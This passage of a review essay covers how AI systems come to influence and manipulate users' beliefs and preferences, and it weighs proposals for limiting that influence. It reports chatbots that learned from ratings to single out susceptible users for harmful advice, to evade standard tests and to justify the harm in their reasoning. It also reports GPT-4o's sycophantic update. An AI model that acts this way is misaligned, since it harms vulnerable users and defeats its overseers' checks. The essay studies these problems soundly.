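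Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy task with a group of users in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and encouraged them to use drugs, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the details didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the ratings.

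The safeguards only partly helped. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on the standard tests, because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning didn't help much in detecting the harm either, because the chatbot usually justified harmful replies as good for the user.

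Experiments with simulated users can show that a chatbot will learn to exploit bad ratings, even if very few users give them. They can't show how many real people give such ratings, or how real people would respond to the chatbot. Williams and colleagues admit that the smoking task is unrealistic, because the simulation gave users a good experience if they went ahead. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough for the problem to arise. This seems right, but how much harm to expect still depends on the size of that minority. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, because training on longer ones was unstable, so the experiment can't show what a chatbot might learn to do to someone over months.

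OpenAI had a milder version of the problem the following spring. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

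Along with several other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had not isolated the effect of the ratings, so they probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that encouraged sycophancy, so they were poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give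 more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, although it can also reward slower kinds of influence.

### Signs of harm in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study comes partly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this isn't a demanding standard because there were only four levels, from none to severe.

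Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Across all three kinds, moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore obscures the higher risk in some topics, much as the standard tests obscured the risk to Williams and colleagues' 2%.

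Actual harm is harder to see in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had taken on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often won't go back to tell it.

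Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where people showed signs of having acted against their values, often with regret, but above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm that users notice but may reward harm they don't, as in the simulated therapy task.

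A reward model doesn't have to reproduce this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic reward model to choose among replies to 360 made-up prompts. Picking the highest-scoring replies didn't raise the rate of problematic ones much, but it didn't lower it much either.

Risky conversations also became a larger share of rated conversations over the year, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. More fundamentally, the study looks at conversations one at a time and has no comparison group. Somebody who believes their neighbours are spying on them may have believed it before they opened the chat. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the AI changed that person's beliefs.

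### Opinions, reported values and lasting preferences

Most experiments so far have measured opinions on particular questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. People in one of these two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

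Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Their study is good evidence about policies that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about relationships or health, which people raise themselves and where Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates of risk.

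Some changes of opinion also last much longer than others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at a follow-up in September 2026. By contrast, the drop in conspiracy beliefs mentioned earlier was still there after two months.

Values are broader than opinions, because they guide choices across many situations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for strangers facing three dilemmas. In one, a person must decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text instead. The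 chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values after each dilemma.

After the conversations, people's answers gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and status, relative to social ones. The three conversation groups shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations ($d$) compared with the readers. No reliable difference remained after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, but this was partly because the readers' answers had also moved toward personal interests. The conversation groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points on the questionnaire's scale while the readers rose by 0.11, so the shift shrank but did not disappear completely. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so the design can't separate the effect of talking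 to an AI from that of spending more time on the problem.

How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how far their answers moved, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the effect. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active while someone makes a judgement from their underlying ranking of values, which usually takes years to change. A shift that fades by the next task is a change in the active values and isn't evidence that the person's lasting preferences have changed.

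None of these experiments followed people long enough to detect a change in lasting preferences. The X study checked for a deeper political change and found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the study's authors works, notes that such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

A brief shift can have lasting effects if someone makes a big decision during it. A person who accepts the job in the other city right after such a conversation will live there long after the shift has faded, and the job may change what they value, as police work would for Aneri. Similarly, people on X followed new accounts under the algorithm and kept following them afterwards. To detect this kind of influence, researchers would have to track people's decisions as well as their questionnaire answers.

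## Deciding which influence is acceptable

A developer who knows how a system changes its users still has to decide which changes to allow. Carroll and colleagues argue that no general objective can settle this. Bob and Diana have identical models, although many people would object to his conversion and approve of her nudge. Any objective that uses only states, transitions and rewards will rank the actions the same way for both, so an AI following it will influence both or neither. If the AI should influence one but not the other, it will make the wrong choice for one of them.

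Carroll and colleagues concede that fuller descriptions might distinguish the two. But developers learn rewards from what people report or do, and a tired person and a sceptical one could easily lead them to the same numbers. Even their true rewards might be numerically equal, because −100 may not mean as much for Diana as it does for Bob.

This is a good argument against relying on rewards alone, but it doesn't show that an AI can't tell the two cases apart, since any current chatbot can distinguish a workout from a conspiracy theory. Somebody still has to decide which differences matter. It might matter that the theory is false, that tiredness passes, or that Diana chose to use a trainer. Not everyone shares the intuition about Diana. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving her alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

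### Tests for a legitimate change

Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. A change in someone's values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, for example through reflection rather than manipulation. It is hard to define "acceptable" without simply listing the changes one likes.

Philosophers who write about nudges have proposed tests for which ones are acceptable. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's conversion passes this test because he is delighted with it afterwards. Pettigrew therefore requires people to agree to the nudge both before and after it, and ParetoUD extends this condition to whole policies. This condition protects Bob, but given the model's scores it also rules out Diana's trainer, which the first test allows.

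Pettigrew's test is more flexible than this suggests, because it depends on a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to their other selves. On the couch, Diana may want to be left alone and still agree that a nudge would do her good. Bob would presumably neither want the influence nor agree that it would do him good. The test can then separate the two cases, but only if somebody asks Diana and Bob for their overall judgements, which the DR-MDP doesn't include.

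The missing answer is a preference about how one's own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP to include such preferences, and one simple way would be to add a term to the reward:

$$R_\theta(s, a, s') + M_\theta(\theta_t \to \theta_{t+1})$$

Here $M_\theta$ measures how much the person in state $\theta$ welcomes or resents the change. Suppose the tired Diana assigns +150 to becoming energised, and Bob as he is now assigns −150 to becoming a believer. A single nudge now scores 50 by Diana's present evaluation, more than the 10 for inaction, while a single exposure scores −250 by Bob's, so the two models no longer match.

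People's preferences about their own preferences can change too, so the same conflict may arise among them. The economist David George replied that most changes affect what people want but not what they want to want. He argued that as long as the two don't change together, one can still judge whether a person is better off. A smoker who wishes they didn't crave cigarettes is an easy case. Diana probably still wants to be fit after an evening on the couch, too. But asking people about their own changes is least useful when manipulation has been most effective. For example, a conspiracy theory can change Bob's idea of what a sensible person believes, and then he will be glad that he changed.

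### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with the standards of its role instead of with preferences. In their view, a narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. People already judge human helpers this way. A secretary who wore an employer down until he accepted anything would be a bad secretary, even if the employer was pleased.

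On a natural reading of the ideal, a good assistant recognises that it may be wrong about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values grow without manipulating or restricting them. Leaving hard choices to the person fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' wider argument that some values may have no common scale. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, may have no set amount of conformity she would trade for independence, and so nothing for an assistant to discover. In that case, an assistant that calculated the best job for her would be making up the answer.

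The ideal has two weaknesses. It forbids manipulation without defining it, so it assumes the distinction between manipulation and acceptable influence that the tests above were meant to supply. It also depends on who writes it. A company that earns money from engagement might describe a good assistant differently than a group of patients would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards, and that different systems should have different standards.

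Having people negotiate standards for acceptable influence seems fairer than leaving this contested question to engineers, but it gives a developer little guidance until people agree. The negotiators may also have spent years using AI assistants, so the standards could reflect preferences that earlier systems helped to form.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason. People help friends whose preferences change, mostly in ways that others find acceptable, without a full theory of how to do it. Societies likewise make collective decisions even though theorists have proved that no method of combining preferences is perfect. The comparison is encouraging, but a company may gain from making someone easier to please, which a friend usually doesn't. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure will often work against users' well-being.

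### Limiting how far a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran's approach, Constructive Alignment, aims to govern how a person's preferences change over time. A developer would set limits on how the system may change people, then maximise an estimate of their well-being within those limits. Kanwal and Tran call the limits meta-preferences, although the limits come from the researchers rather than the user.

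| Limit | What it requires | Does it separate Bob from Diana? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little added conflict between a person's passing wants, goals, identity and values | Possibly, if exercise fits Diana's deeper values |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back from the end | No, both approve afterwards |
| Bounded influence | No large or sudden departure from a baseline | No, both change equally |
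| Epistemic integrity | No increase, on average, in factual errors that shape preferences | Yes, if the theories are false and the trainer is honest |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More options kept open when the system is less sure what the person wants | Depends on what each change makes harder later |

The limit on influence is close to the penalties for recommender systems described earlier. Over a whole interaction, it requires

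$$\sum_t d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \leq B$$

where $d$ is the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy $\pi$ and those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and $B$ is the total change allowed. A further cap applies to each step. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For teaching software it could be a human tutor, which makes sense because a tutor who never changed a pupil would be useless. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's existing path is already harmful, as in addiction.

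Epistemic integrity best explains the different reactions to Bob and Diana, but it covers only factual errors, so it doesn't help with Aneri's jobs, where neither set of values rests on a mistake. It also has a loophole, since a chatbot that omits the risks of smoking may leave a user's mistaken belief unchanged and so stay within the limit.

Kanwal and Tran also separate what an AI learns to do from how its designers present its output. A health app that always quotes survival rates instead of death rates may shift people's choices even if its AI has learned nothing about persuasion. The distinction is useful for reviewers, who might otherwise examine the model and ignore the interface.

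Nobody could implement the full scheme yet, because Kanwal and Tran leave the measures, thresholds and baseline open, and well-being is no easier to observe than a true reward function. Their more practical suggestion is to demand more of systems with more influence. A tool people use briefly may need only a simple model of its users, while an AI companion that remembers them for years should meet stricter requirements.

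### Recording why people value things

Another response is to change what a system records about people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a list of preferences can't distinguish a choice made from conviction from one made under social pressure or addiction. It proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about, why, and how their values fit together. The "full stack" includes the companies, markets and governments around an AI system, because a company's incentives can lead it to turn a user's wish for friendship into a target for daily use.

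One method they describe comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A chatbot interviewed people about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. When they thought about what mattered in that advice, they mentioned things like giving her a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair.

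The philosophy behind such methods also offers a test for value change, under which a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one or resolves a conflict. For example, somebody torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, and then know when each should come first. This is a plausible account of reflection, but if the person who changed judges the change, Bob can sincerely claim that his new distrust of officials corrects an omission. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question, and they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

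### Written rules and personal profiles

Developers rely heavily on written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Edelman and colleagues criticise this approach because plain text doesn't specify how the principles relate to each other. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers. If developers added "be safe" after an accident, the same AI might refuse to give any medical advice.

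The criticism has some merit, though the interviews described above also produce phrases that an AI must interpret. Edelman and colleagues also point out that after a long conversation, it is hard to distinguish what users themselves wanted from what the AI suggested and they merely accepted.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) keeps preferences as the target but argues that systems should learn each person's preferences separately. Standard RLHF combines everyone's ratings, so if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the chatbot will learn to be direct with everybody.

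Gârbacea admits that a system with a detailed picture of someone could slowly move their preferences towards whatever benefits the system's owner. It might also make them so comfortable with their present values that they never reconsider them. In defence, Gârbacea argues that averaging people's preferences also influences them, by making them more alike, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

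Other evidence suggests that avoiding personal profiles doesn't prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to identify, from details in the conversation alone, the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice. But a profile built up over months would presumably make such targeting easier and so increase the risk.

Gârbacea's safeguards give developers more to act on now than the other proposals do. Under these safeguards, developers may let a system adapt its tone, length and level of detail freely. On sensitive or value-laden subjects, they should tell users how the system adapts and let them control the adaptation. Facts and safety information should be the same for everyone. Users should be able to inspect, correct and delete their profiles, and what they specify should override what the system inferred.

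These rules depend on whether behaviour mainly affects the user or affects others. That distinction is a poor guide to influence on preferences, because changing what someone wants mainly affects that person. Giving people control over their profile also protects them less once their preferences have shifted, since the new profile will look correct to them.

### What Alice's assistant should do

When Alice asks for fast food, her assistant has to weigh the request against her earlier instruction to refuse it, which was an attempt to bind herself. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who enlist others to enforce rules on them, and Carroll and colleagues note that an AI can be a reliable enforcer if the person can't switch it off. Alice's case is less clear than the ones economists usually study, where it is clear which self is right. She may be giving in to a craving, but she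 may also have recovered, or decided that the diet isn't worth it.

The advice below is partly inference, since most of these proposals set out general principles and don't discuss her case.

| Approach | Likely advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Refuse | Only the earlier Alice's scores count |
| Real-time or final reward | Order, and soothe her worries if that pays off | A contented Alice gives higher scores |
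| ParetoUD | Don't order, if inaction is the baseline | The earlier Alice would lose by it |
| Good assistant | Ask what has changed, remind her of her reasons, then probably let her decide | She should make the hard choice herself |
| Constructive Alignment | Support the commitment, without false reassurance | A craving may conflict with her deeper values |
| Full-Stack Alignment | Find out what she wanted from being healthy | The value behind the ban matters more than its wording |
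| Learning individual preferences | Probably order, with accurate health information | Users should be able to override their profiles |

Under all of the last four approaches, the assistant would not be allowed to soothe Alice's worries just to make her easier to satisfy. This shared rule matters more than the differences over one meal, because a burger does limited harm, while months of reassurance could change what she wants. Developers can apply this rule without resolving the other differences, for example by testing whether an assistant plays down health risks to users who would be happier not hearing about them.

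The approaches differ in how much authority they give the earlier Alice. Constructive Alignment gives weight to lasting commitments, which favours the ban. Gârbacea's emphasis on user control favours the latest request, but the ban was also an explicit instruction, so a written rule to follow the user's instructions wouldn't resolve the conflict. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the answer may depend on the assistant's role. Most people would expect a delivery app to take the order and a health coach to object, and a general assistant could fill either role.

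*Full-Stack Alignment* asks what a person hopes to gain from the help they request, a question the others can miss. Edelman and colleagues suggest that someone who asks for help with healthy living may care more about vitality and joy than about their test results. If Alice wanted the energy to enjoy time with her family, an occasional burger with them might fit her aim, though it might not if she has a serious heart condition.

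An assistant could avoid some of the conflict by asking Alice, when she first sets the ban, what should count as a real change of mind. She might tell it to drop the ban if she repeats the request a day later, or if her doctor says she no longer needs the diet. Her answer would be a preference about how her own preferences may change, and the assistant could use it to tell a craving from a reconsideration. Alice could still reject these conditions later, and if she had no way to change them, the problem of lock-in would return.
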